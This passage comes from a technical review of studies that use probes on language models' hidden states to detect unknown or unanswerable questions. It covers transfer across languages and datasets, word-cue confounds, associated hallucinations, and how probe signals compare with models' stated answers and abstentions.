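Most of the probes and interventions above used questions in one language, from one dataset, about one kind of unknown. If a single subspace tracks whether a model can answer, a direction estimated from one set of questions should still separate known from unknown questions when the language, subject or wording changes. It should also separate right answers from every kind of wrong answer. In tests, such directions transfer well between languages but unevenly between datasets, and they fail to detect many wrong answers about people familiar to the model.

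### Languages

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained probes to separate questions with false premises from questions with true ones, using the same questions in eight languages, including English, Chinese, Thai, Khmer and Lao. Annotators reversed the premise of each question in an English dataset, so that "When did Google release ChatGPT?" became "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?". GPT-4o translated the questions, and linguists checked the translations. Two other datasets compared invented entities with real ones, and false statements with true ones. None of these labels depends on the model, so the study tests for answerability, entity familiarity and truth, and only indirectly for whether a model knows an answer.

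The researchers trained a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state for each layer and language, then measured its accuracy on the other languages. This cross-language accuracy was lowest at layer 3 and highest at layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and it peaked in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It fell near the output in both models. These results fit an earlier proposal that models convert text from different languages into a shared representation in their middle layers, then convert back to the original language to produce output.

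Much of the difference between languages turned out to be a constant offset. Let $\mu_s$ be the average hidden state in the language the probe was trained on, and $\mu_t$ the average in the new language. Xiao and colleagues moved each state from the new language by the difference:

$$h' = h + (\mu_s - \mu_t)$$

This alone improved transfer a lot. Their second method uses translated pairs of questions to find the matrix that best converts one language's hidden states into the other's:

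$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert H_s - H_t W \rVert^2$$

Each row of $H_s$ and the matching row of $H_t$ hold the hidden states for the same question in the two languages. After this conversion, a probe was almost as accurate on a new language as on the one it was trained on. Neither method retrains the probe or requires labels showing which questions have false premises. The results suggest that the signal has nearly the same form in each language, apart from a shift and some rotation and stretching.

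In Qwen2.5-14B, a probe trained on another language was more accurate for some languages than their own probe. A probe trained on Chinese correctly classified 88.3% of converted Thai questions and 88.6% of Malay ones, a Malay probe 88.2% of Khmer ones, and a Thai probe 86.6% of Lao ones. These are the best results over all combinations of layer and probe language, so small advantages over a language's own probe may be due to chance.

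Transfer also depended on which language the probe was trained on. At the layer where transfer was best, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English but 79% accurate on Khmer, a language with much less training text. A probe trained on Khmer was about equally accurate on every language. When Xiao and colleagues converted other languages into the Khmer space, the Khmer probe was more accurate on them than on Khmer.

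Khmer hidden states occupy a more compact space, so converting hidden states from other languages into that space may remove details specific to those languages. The participation ratio was 26.3 for English and 15.9 for Khmer, and converting English into the Khmer space lowered it to 19.3. The number of components needed to hold 95% of the variance fell from 116 to 87.

But these figures describe the overall spread of the hidden states, which doesn't determine how well the two classes separate. Some of the fall is also expected from any least-squares conversion, since predictions usually vary less than the values they predict. Converting Khmer into the English space also reduced the number of components, from 103 to 97, although it raised the participation ratio. A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that the model is worse at Khmer, so its Khmer hidden states carry a weaker signal.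 Every probe would then do worse on Khmer, even the Khmer probe.

Training Qwen2.5-7B to translate questions, without their answers, from Khmer to English raised the probes' average accuracy by 2.3% at the best layer, to 88%. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar training raised it by more than 10% in the upper layers. These gains are further evidence that better alignment between languages improves transfer.

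A probe that works in both English and Thai can't depend on English vocabulary. It could still depend on the question's content, such as a false premise, which is false in every language. To test whether the shared signal reflects the model's own knowledge, researchers would need questions that the model can answer in English but not in Khmer. If the probe tracks knowledge and not only the question's content, it should score the two versions differently.

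### Datasets

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) labelled questions by whether the model answered them correctly, so they compared known with unknown questions. They used nine models and 16 datasets covering trivia, common sense, school science, mathematics, programming and questions with several answers. For each dataset and layer, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden states and called its weight vector an uncertainty vector.

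In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer's accuracy ranged from 0.58 on GSM8K to about 0.76 on TriviaQA, PopQA and two other factual datasets. But a vector from one dataset usually did little better than guessing on another. At layer 22, the cosine between vectors from different datasets was nearly always close to zero. The main exception was a vector trained on all 16 datasets. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models represent several largely independent types of uncertainty.

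The low cosines are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because two noisy estimates of the same direction can also be nearly perpendicular. Suppose the best possible direction has an AUROC of 0.98 and the hidden states vary equally in all directions. An estimate whose cosine with that direction is 0.3 would still have an AUROC of about 0.73, but two independent estimates of this quality would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with each other. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how low the cosine can go from noise alone, but the paper doesn't report this.

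The poor transfer is better evidence, but it may exaggerate the differences between datasets because Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy with the original cut-off. Lavi and colleagues found with their SQuAD direction that accuracy measured this way can be low on a new dataset even when the direction still separates the classes.

This may explain part of the conflict with Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose trivia direction predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and arithmetic. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, and used a difference of means, which is less likely than a logistic regression to fit the peculiarities of a dataset. The two studies' results are closer on word problems, where the trivia direction also failed.

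Vectors transferred better between related datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors trained on GSM8K, ASDiv and SVAMP, all sets of math word problems, predicted success on one another's datasets. Some vectors from factual datasets also transferred, occasionally as well as a vector trained on the target dataset. There therefore seem to be fewer distinct directions than datasets. The joint training by Cho and colleagues suggests that a shared direction could also exist alongside the dataset-specific ones.

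Some of the dataset-specific directions probably have little to do with uncertainty. Seo and colleagues point out that many datasets list only one of several correct answers. If the answer key for Daniel Bernoulli's field contains only "physics", a model that answers "mathematics" gets marked wrong. When such gaps are concentrated in certain subjects, a probe can predict the "wrong" answers by detecting the subject. Another dataset will have gaps in other subjects, so the direction the probe learned won't transfer.

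Probes applied to supplied answers can also fail on datasets they weren't trained on. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA was close to 50% accurate on other datasets, about ten percentage points lower than asking the model to judge the answers itself.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improves the signal and helps vectors transfer. The published accuracies support the claim of an improved signal in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average over the 16 datasets is 0.73 with instruction tuning and 0.69 without. In Qwen3-14B, both averages are about 0.72. These averages use the best layer for each dataset, while Cohen and colleagues base their claim on curves that average over datasets at each layer. Instruction tuning may therefore make the signal available in earlier layers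 without making it stronger in the best layer.

### Word cues in unanswerable questions

A direction may also fail to transfer because it depends on the words that happen to mark one class in a dataset. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested for this using questions that are unanswerable for three different reasons:

- **The question leaves something out.** SUM and UMWP contain mathematical problems with missing information.
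- **The passage leaves something out.** SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue pair questions with passages that may not contain the answer.
- **Nobody knows.** SelfAware and KUQ contain questions such as "Did we invent math or discover it?".

Logistic regression probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. The average AUROC within a dataset was between 0.94 and 0.98. The probes also transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 for mathematics and 0.77 to 0.90 for passages.

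How well probes transferred between questions that were unknown for different reasons depended on the layer. At the layer that worked best for four of the datasets, AUROC for transfer between mathematics and SQuAD ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding the other two datasets changed the best layer in three models, and the range widened to 0.38–0.94. Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46–0.57 on SUM, even though they separated SelfAware's own questions almost perfectly. This looks like evidence that questions nobody can answer have a separate direction.

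The answerable questions in SelfAware and KUQ come from ordinary factual datasets and the unanswerable ones come from elsewhere, so the two classes differ in style. Kamiński and colleagues trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words in each question and give more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on both datasets without using a language model. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it scored 0.89 to 0.91, so a subspace that transfers between the two datasets could still be tracking word cues.

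The word-count classifier failed on SUM and MuSiQue, where each unanswerable example is a slightly altered copy of an answerable one. It scored 0.48 on MuSiQue and 0.24 on SUM. The SUM score is far below 0.5 probably because many test questions were nearly identical to a training question with the opposite label.

To find out what remains without the word cues, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the question's word counts and subtracted the prediction:

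$$h_{\text{res}} = h - \hat h(t)$$

Here $t$ is the list of word features and $\hat h(t)$ is the hidden state predicted from them. For example, if questions that contain "should" tend to lie 2 units further along some axis, the method subtracts about 2 units along that axis from every such question. The remainder is the difference between a question's hidden state and what its words alone would predict. The researchers learned the prediction rule from the training questions only, then trained and tested a new probe on the remainders.

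The new probes still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so the hidden states contain information about unanswerability that word counts don't capture. Some of that information may still be about style, because word counts ignore word order and a rule learned from a few hundred questions will miss some of the effect of rarer words. The method could also remove part of the real signal, since questions about the future or about taste naturally use different words. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that only a dataset with matched wording would resolve this.

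The tests gave less support for a separate direction. The table shows AUROCs for transfer from SelfAware. "Math" is the average for SUM and UMWP, and the KUQ column averages transfer in both directions.

| Model | To SUM, original states | To SUM, word part removed | To and from KUQ, word part removed | To math, word part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
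| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Removing the word cues improved transfer to SUM in every model, and by more than 0.2 in three of them. The original probes seem to have failed on mathematics partly because they relied on the style of SelfAware's questions. If questions that nobody can answer had their own direction, transfer to KUQ should also be clearly better than transfer to mathematics. It was clearly better only in Granite. In both Gemma models, transfer to mathematics was better, and in the other three models the difference was about 0.02.

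Angles between the class-mean differences gave equally mixed results. In all six models, the SelfAware direction was further from the directions for the other two kinds of question than those two were from each other, by 5° to 16°. Noise does not fully explain this difference, because directions from two halves of the same dataset were only 14° to 29° apart. But after the researchers corrected for unequal variance, as LDA does, the difference was not significantly positive in any model and was significantly negative in three. The researchers, who had fixed their criteria before each analysis, concluded that the question remains open.

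Kamiński and colleagues tested whether probes trained on single questions also work on conversations. They built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information yet. In three of four models, the single-question probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they normally work best, and the lowest-scoring probes ranked most turns backwards. So a direction that detects missing information in a single question doesn't detect it in general. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but word counts alone reached 0.91.

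### Typos and paraphrases

Transfer tests leave open whether a poor result comes from the probe or from the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes by training new probes on altered text. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, reordering their words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered text was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives the actual words a low probability.

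In Llama 3.1 8B, probes achieved an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements in a simple true-or-false dataset. The AUROC fell as the perplexity of altered statements rose, even though each probe had trained on text altered in the same way. It also fell on three other datasets, most steeply on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The decline on MMLU persisted when the researchers kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly before they were altered.

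Haller and colleagues conclude that models have shallow knowledge tied to the wording of their training text. The model may also have failed to parse the altered text. If a typo turns a name into a string of unfamiliar tokens, the model may not recognize the person, even if it has learned facts about them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could have the model correct the statement first and check whether the signal returns.

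Natural rewording did much less damage in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024). The test replaced every question or statement with a random paraphrase and was repeated ten times. A trained probe varied more than the other methods, but only by about three percentage points. This result is for whole datasets, where rises in some scores could offset falls in others, so the probe may still have classified many individual questions differently.

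### Errors that rely on real associations

All these studies treat wrong answers as one class. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide them in two. An unassociated hallucination is a guess, such as when a model that has never encountered Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland. In an associated hallucination, the model has learned a real connection between the subject and the wrong answer, such as when it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues propose that associated hallucinations come from the same process as correct recall.

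Their data consist of 12,293 prompts about the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people listed in Wikidata. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each prompt by greedy decoding. To classify a wrong answer, the researchers ran the prompt again while preventing the last token from attending to the person's name. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

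At the last token of the prompt, associated errors overlapped with correct answers. The researchers measured the overlap with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The coefficient was 0.00 between correct answers and associated errors in both Llama and Mistral, compared with 0.40 in Llama and 0.33 in Mistral between correct answers and unassociated errors.

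The hidden states of unassociated errors were also more similar to one another. At layer 25 of Llama, pairs of them had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for pairs of correct answers or pairs of associated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that when little information about the person reaches the last token, its hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for everyone. The unknown class therefore seems more compact in this setting. But the hidden states weren't centred, so the high cosine similarity may reflect a large shared offset and doesn't show that the class varies along fewer directions.

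Next, the researchers trained probes to detect each type of error, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
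| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's hidden state at the last token gave an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. Comparing five sampled answers to each question also did worse on associated errors, with AUROCs in both models of about 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

Page views alone detected unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states did, so much of this signal could be entity familiarity. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Excluding unassociated errors, about one in five answers about the most-viewed people was wrong. Familiarity can't separate these associated errors from correct answers, just as the Bielik models' response to famous names was a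 poor indicator of whether their descriptions were accurate.

Fine-tuning the model to refuse had the same limit. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new prompts that had led to such errors, but it refused prompts that had led to associated errors (28%) about as often as those it had answered correctly (29.5%). After training on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to them.

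Part of the overlap follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups. They selected associated errors for their strong reliance on the person's name, which they also consider typical of recall. They acknowledge that this makes the attention results expected, but argue that the hidden states provide independent evidence. That evidence is only partly independent, because the hidden state at the last token depends on the information that attention moves there.

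A model may rely strongly on a name without having learned anything about the person. Three of the four prompts ask for a relative, and a model could guess that the father of an unknown John Harlow is called William Harlow. Blocking attention to the name would stop the model from copying the surname and change its predictions considerably, so some of these errors could end up in the associated group. Checking whether each wrong answer appears alongside the person in training text would show how common this is.

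### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. Common misconceptions are a good test of this because they are false claims that a model has probably read many times, so a signal that reflected only recall shouldn't distinguish them from facts. Yet probes trained on TruthfulQA separate misconceptions from right answers well, with an AUROC of up to 0.95 in the study by Cho and colleagues. Haller and colleagues also found a clear separation with the original wording, with an AUROC of at least 0.75.

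The two results may be compatible, because the TruthfulQA probes read a supplied answer, while Cheang and colleagues read the hidden state before the model answers. Once the misconception is in the text, the model could recognize it as a well-known mistake just by recalling training text about it, including articles that debunk it. TruthfulQA's right and wrong answers may also differ in style, which would help explain why a probe trained only on that dataset did poorly on others.

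The studies' results are closer for answers that models choose themselves. Cho and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.69 for Qwen2 7B's own answers on CommonsenseQA, and Cheang and colleagues got 0.69 and 0.63 for associated errors. The tasks are too different for the matching 0.69 figures to mean much, but both studies suggest that a model's own plausible mistakes are much harder to detect than the wrong answers in a dataset.

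The evidence does not support the strict conclusion that hidden states carry no information about truth beyond recall. An AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance. The last-token probe used only the final layer, while Cohen and colleagues found that layers between halfway and three quarters of the way through a model usually work best. A probe there might detect more associated errors. On the other hand, if these errors are more common for one of the four relations, a probe could reach 0.69 partly by detecting which relation the prompt is about.

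A more direct test would use questions that the model answers with a common misconception. Researchers could pair each one with a question about the same subject that the model answers correctly, and read the hidden states before it answers. Familiarity would then be about equal in both groups, and the model would probably be recalling something in each case. If a probe trained on some subjects could separate the pairs on others, the hidden states would have to contain something closer to truth than familiarity or recall.

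## Comparisons of the internal signal with what the model says

A probe that detects unknown questions from a model's hidden states is useful in practice only to the extent that its results differ from what the model says, such as when the model answers a question that the probe marks as unknown. Several studies have compared the two on obscure facts, multiple-choice questions and mathematical problems. In most, the probe did better than the model's output, but part of its advantage may come from the labels used to train it.

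### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues scored the same right and wrong answers using the model's hidden states (internal scores) and its output probabilities (external scores). They say a model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal score ranks the right answer above the wrong one in more pairs than any external score does.

One study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used a larger model to grade them. For the 64% of questions where the tested model hadn't produced the dataset's correct answer, the study added that answer.

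The best external score was the probability that the model would agree when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The internal score beat it for all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, the same as if one score ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the other 50%. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs. Asking the model to check each answer ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

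For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the samples contained it. The share falls to 7.2% if the model's probability of writing the right answer must also be below 1%. This is far more than chance would give. The published counts for the marriage questions imply more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 1% of the time.

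Any rule that counts right answers in a sample would class these questions as unknown, while the ranking rule would class them as known. A question-only probe trained on sampled answers would learn to class them as unknown.

### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge

The internal score comes from a logistic regression probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and a proposed answer. The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts from its own training data, because it trained on 2,000 questions, filtered to remove overlap with the facts in the test, and did almost as well with 1,000.

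Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer. For each question, they used a right answer that the model had given by greedy decoding and a wrong one sampled at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. If the right answers had come from known questions and the wrong ones from unknown questions, the probe could have succeeded by recognizing which questions were known, and that wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

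The probe may still have learned to give higher scores to tidy answers in the dataset's style, because all the right answers in its training data matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The right answers that the researchers added to the test have that style too, which could inflate the 9%. Adding wrong answers from the same dataset, such as another person's spouse, would show how much style affects the result.

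The problem doesn't arise when the probe chooses only among answers that the model wrote itself. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly for each way of choosing the final answer.

| Choice of answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Sample with the highest probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
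| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

The probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding and 1.4 over choosing the most probable sample. This is a small gain for 1,000 samples per question. Gemma gained the least, although it had the largest gap between internal and external rankings, so a large gap doesn't mean the probe can recover many more right answers. The much higher accuracy in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because someone would have to supply the right answer.

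### Knowledge and choice in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question contains the right answer, so the model only has to select it. Park and colleagues trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, then how many percentage points accuracy changes when the first probe chooses the answer instead.

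| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
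| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |

The gap nearly disappears on most tests of factual knowledge. This is consistent with the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues reported, because much of the gap they found involved obscure answers that the model failed to produce, whereas here the prompt supplies the answer.

The largest gaps occur on datasets where a particular way of answering is often correct. In the BBQ data, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The probe was trained on the answer key, so it could have learned that this option is often right even if the model had no hidden knowledge of the particular case. A probe trained on TruthfulQA could similarly learn that popular beliefs are usually wrong in that dataset. Fine-tuning the model on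 the same answer key would show how much of the gap comes from learning such patterns.

Park and colleagues also treated each probe's weights as a subspace. With four options, a probe has four weight vectors, so its subspace has at most four dimensions. The subspace's size therefore isn't evidence about how many dimensions knowledge needs. In the later layers, the average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces rose to nearly 90°, about the same as for random subspaces.

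Benchmarks with larger angles had larger gaps, with a rank correlation over eight benchmarks of 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen (p = 0.11). Some correlation is inevitable because the two probes share most of their labels when the model is usually right. On ARC-Challenge, the correct option and Qwen's choice are the same for 91% of questions, so the two probes should find similar directions. On TruthfulQA, the labels differ for 41% of questions.

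To make the model act on the knowledge probe, the researchers changed its hidden states with a method called KAPPA:

$$h' = h + W_p\left(W_p^\top W_p\right)^{-1}\left(W_k^\top h - W_p^\top h\right)$$

Here $W_k$ and $W_p$ hold the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes, and the formula omits the constants. Multiplying both sides by $W_p^\top$ gives $W_p^\top h' = W_k^\top h$, so the prediction probe gives each option the score that the knowledge probe gave it. The formula makes the smallest change to $h$ that achieves this.

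The best version of KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, compared with 62.3% for steering with a difference of means. Qwen improved only from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe reached 80.1%. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without answer options, KAPPA raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 91.6% to 90.7%. Subspaces from one dataset often gave little benefit on another, so the method needs labelled questions similar to those the model will face.

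### Solvable problems and the model's verdict

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* uses two probes on a set of 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 variants that are missing essential information or contain a contradiction. One probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the other predicts whether the model's response treats it as solvable. For example, one problem asks for licence plates whose two letters must be both different and the same. Llama 3.1 8B calculated an answer, although the solvability probe classed the problem as unsolvable.

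Both probes read hidden states from 20 tokens spread over the response, so they don't show what the model had computed before it began to write. The angles in the table come from the published cosines.

| Model | AUROC, solvability | AUROC, verdict | Angle between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 75° |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 70° |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 62° |
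| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 60° |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 50° |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 52° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 68° |

The paper concludes that models represent knowledge and verbalization separately. The angles alone are weak evidence for this, because they are well below the 90° expected of random directions and are partly due to noise. The higher AUROC for the verdict is unsurprising, because a response often states its verdict before it ends. The "knowledge" label records only whether the problem is solvable, so it is the same for every model.

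Changing the prompt gave better evidence. When the prompt stated that the problem was very likely unsolvable, the verdict probe's prediction alone changed in 27% to 55% of cases, and the solvability probe's alone changed in 8% to 13%. But 81% of the solvability probe's training examples were unsolvable, so it had probably already classified most of these problems as unsolvable, which would leave few predictions to change.

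The researchers then steered the models with the two directions. In Qwen3-4B, adding them at every token made the model abandon as many as 60% to 80% of the solvable problems, compared with about 1% without steering. Steering only at tokens where the solvability probe put the probability that the problem was unsolvable above 0.5 worked much better, because abstention rose on unsolvable problems and stayed low on solvable ones. The best results came from combining both directions in Qwen3-4B and from using the solvability direction alone in Qwen3-30B.

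This selectivity may come entirely from the probe that decides when to steer. Steering with any direction that increases abstention would be selective if a good detector decided when to apply it. Testing this would require repeating the procedure with an ordinary refusal direction. In Llama and Gemma, steering changed both probes' scores but had no detectable effect on abstention at any strength.

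Other studies have found signals that a probe can read but that have little effect on the output. *Two Refusals or One?* reports a probe with perfect accuracy for epistemic abstention (declining because the answer is unknown), but removing the corresponding direction had little effect. In Llama, removing a separate direction for safety refusals cut those refusals from 98% to 16%, while epistemic abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. This is evidence that the two kinds of refusal don't depend on the same single direction.

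Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, found a direction in the hidden states that indicates whether a model treats a problem as solvable, across mathematics, code, planning and logic. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, steering along this direction left the final answers unchanged. Sanyal and colleagues also found that hidden states vary along many dimensions while the model assesses a problem, and along fewer while it works out the solution. The assessment could therefore be read from one direction even though the hidden states were not confined to a small subspace.

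### A forum experiment on abstention

An experiment published as a forum post found a much larger gap between a probe's performance and the model's behaviour. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and the 3,369 factual and philosophical questions in SelfAware. By layer 15, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

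These percentages measure different things. The post's counts allow a direct comparison:

| Questions | Model abstained | Model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 252 | 780 |
| Answerable | 641 | 1,696 |

The model also abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions, so its own balanced accuracy was about 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. This behaviour may be reasonable, since a model can decline a trivia question because it doesn't know the answer, and can discuss a philosophical question without claiming to settle it. The low abstention rate on unanswerable questions therefore doesn't show that the model failed to use information it had.

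The labels are also uncertain. A model with 3 billion parameters labeled which replies were abstentions, and the author checked 15 of the labels by hand. All 15 were right, but that would happen about one time in five even if 10% of the labels were wrong.

The post used cross-validation, but it didn't compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the question. Kamiński and colleagues found that word counts alone separate this dataset's two classes well, so the probe may have detected mostly differences in style. In the post's results, the unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay slightly further toward the unanswerable side than those it declined, which also fits this explanation. We would expect the reverse if the model used this direction to decide whether to abstain.

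### Abstention training with the clearest cases

Developers can also use a probe to choose training data that teaches a model to abstain. In R-Tuning, the model answers each training question, and researchers replace the target answer with "I don't know" when the model's answer is wrong. An and colleagues argue that this produces misleading examples near the boundary between known and unknown questions, where their probe's AUROC falls below 0.6.

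GeoDe trains a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, applies it to the remaining training questions, and keeps the 25% farthest from the probe's boundary. It then trains the model to answer the questions on the known side correctly and to say "I don't know" to those on the unknown side. If the probe places an unknown question on the known side, the model learns to state a fact it didn't have.

The table gives a reliability score out of 100, which is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones. "Probe labels" uses the probe to label the questions but doesn't discard any near the boundary. The results are for the version that takes only the question as input.

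| Model and test set | R-Tuning | Probe labels | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

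GeoDe beat the better of the other two methods by 0.5 to 5.3 points. Distance from the boundary seems to matter. With equal amounts of data, Qwen scored 77.6 on TriviaQA after training on the questions farthest from the boundary, 74.6 after training on those at middle distances, and 73.2 after training on the nearest. Keeping only questions whose ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong gave 76.2, compared with 75.0 for ordinary R-Tuning. This simpler filter achieved a little under half of GeoDe's gain, and unlike the probe, it needs ten answers per question.

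Qwen scored higher on TriviaQA when GeoDe kept 25% of the questions than when it kept 12.5% (73.4) or 50% (75.6). The paper reports this comparison on the test data, so the main results are slightly too favourable if the comparison guided the choice of 25%.

A combined score can hide a large loss of right answers. In one test where the prompt included a passage containing the answer, training with all the probe's labels led to 67.3% right answers and 13.0% wrong ones, compared with 51.5% and 9.2% with GeoDe. GeoDe reduced wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points but increased abstentions by 19.6 points. If right answers carry no penalty, this is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about five times the penalty for an abstention.

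### Searching for documents when knowledge is missing

A probe could trigger a search for relevant documents instead of making the model abstain. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) propose this in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, using two probes that take the model's hidden states for a question as input. One would predict how often the fact asked about appears in the model's training text, and the system would search when the predicted count is low.

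The other probe would predict how evenly the training text is divided among competing answers, measured by the entropy of their shares, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. For example, if the text names three coaches of a football club equally often, the entropy is 1.10. If one coach accounts for 90% of the mentions and the others for 5% each, the entropy is 0.39. When the entropy is high, the model would spend more time reasoning about which answer is right.

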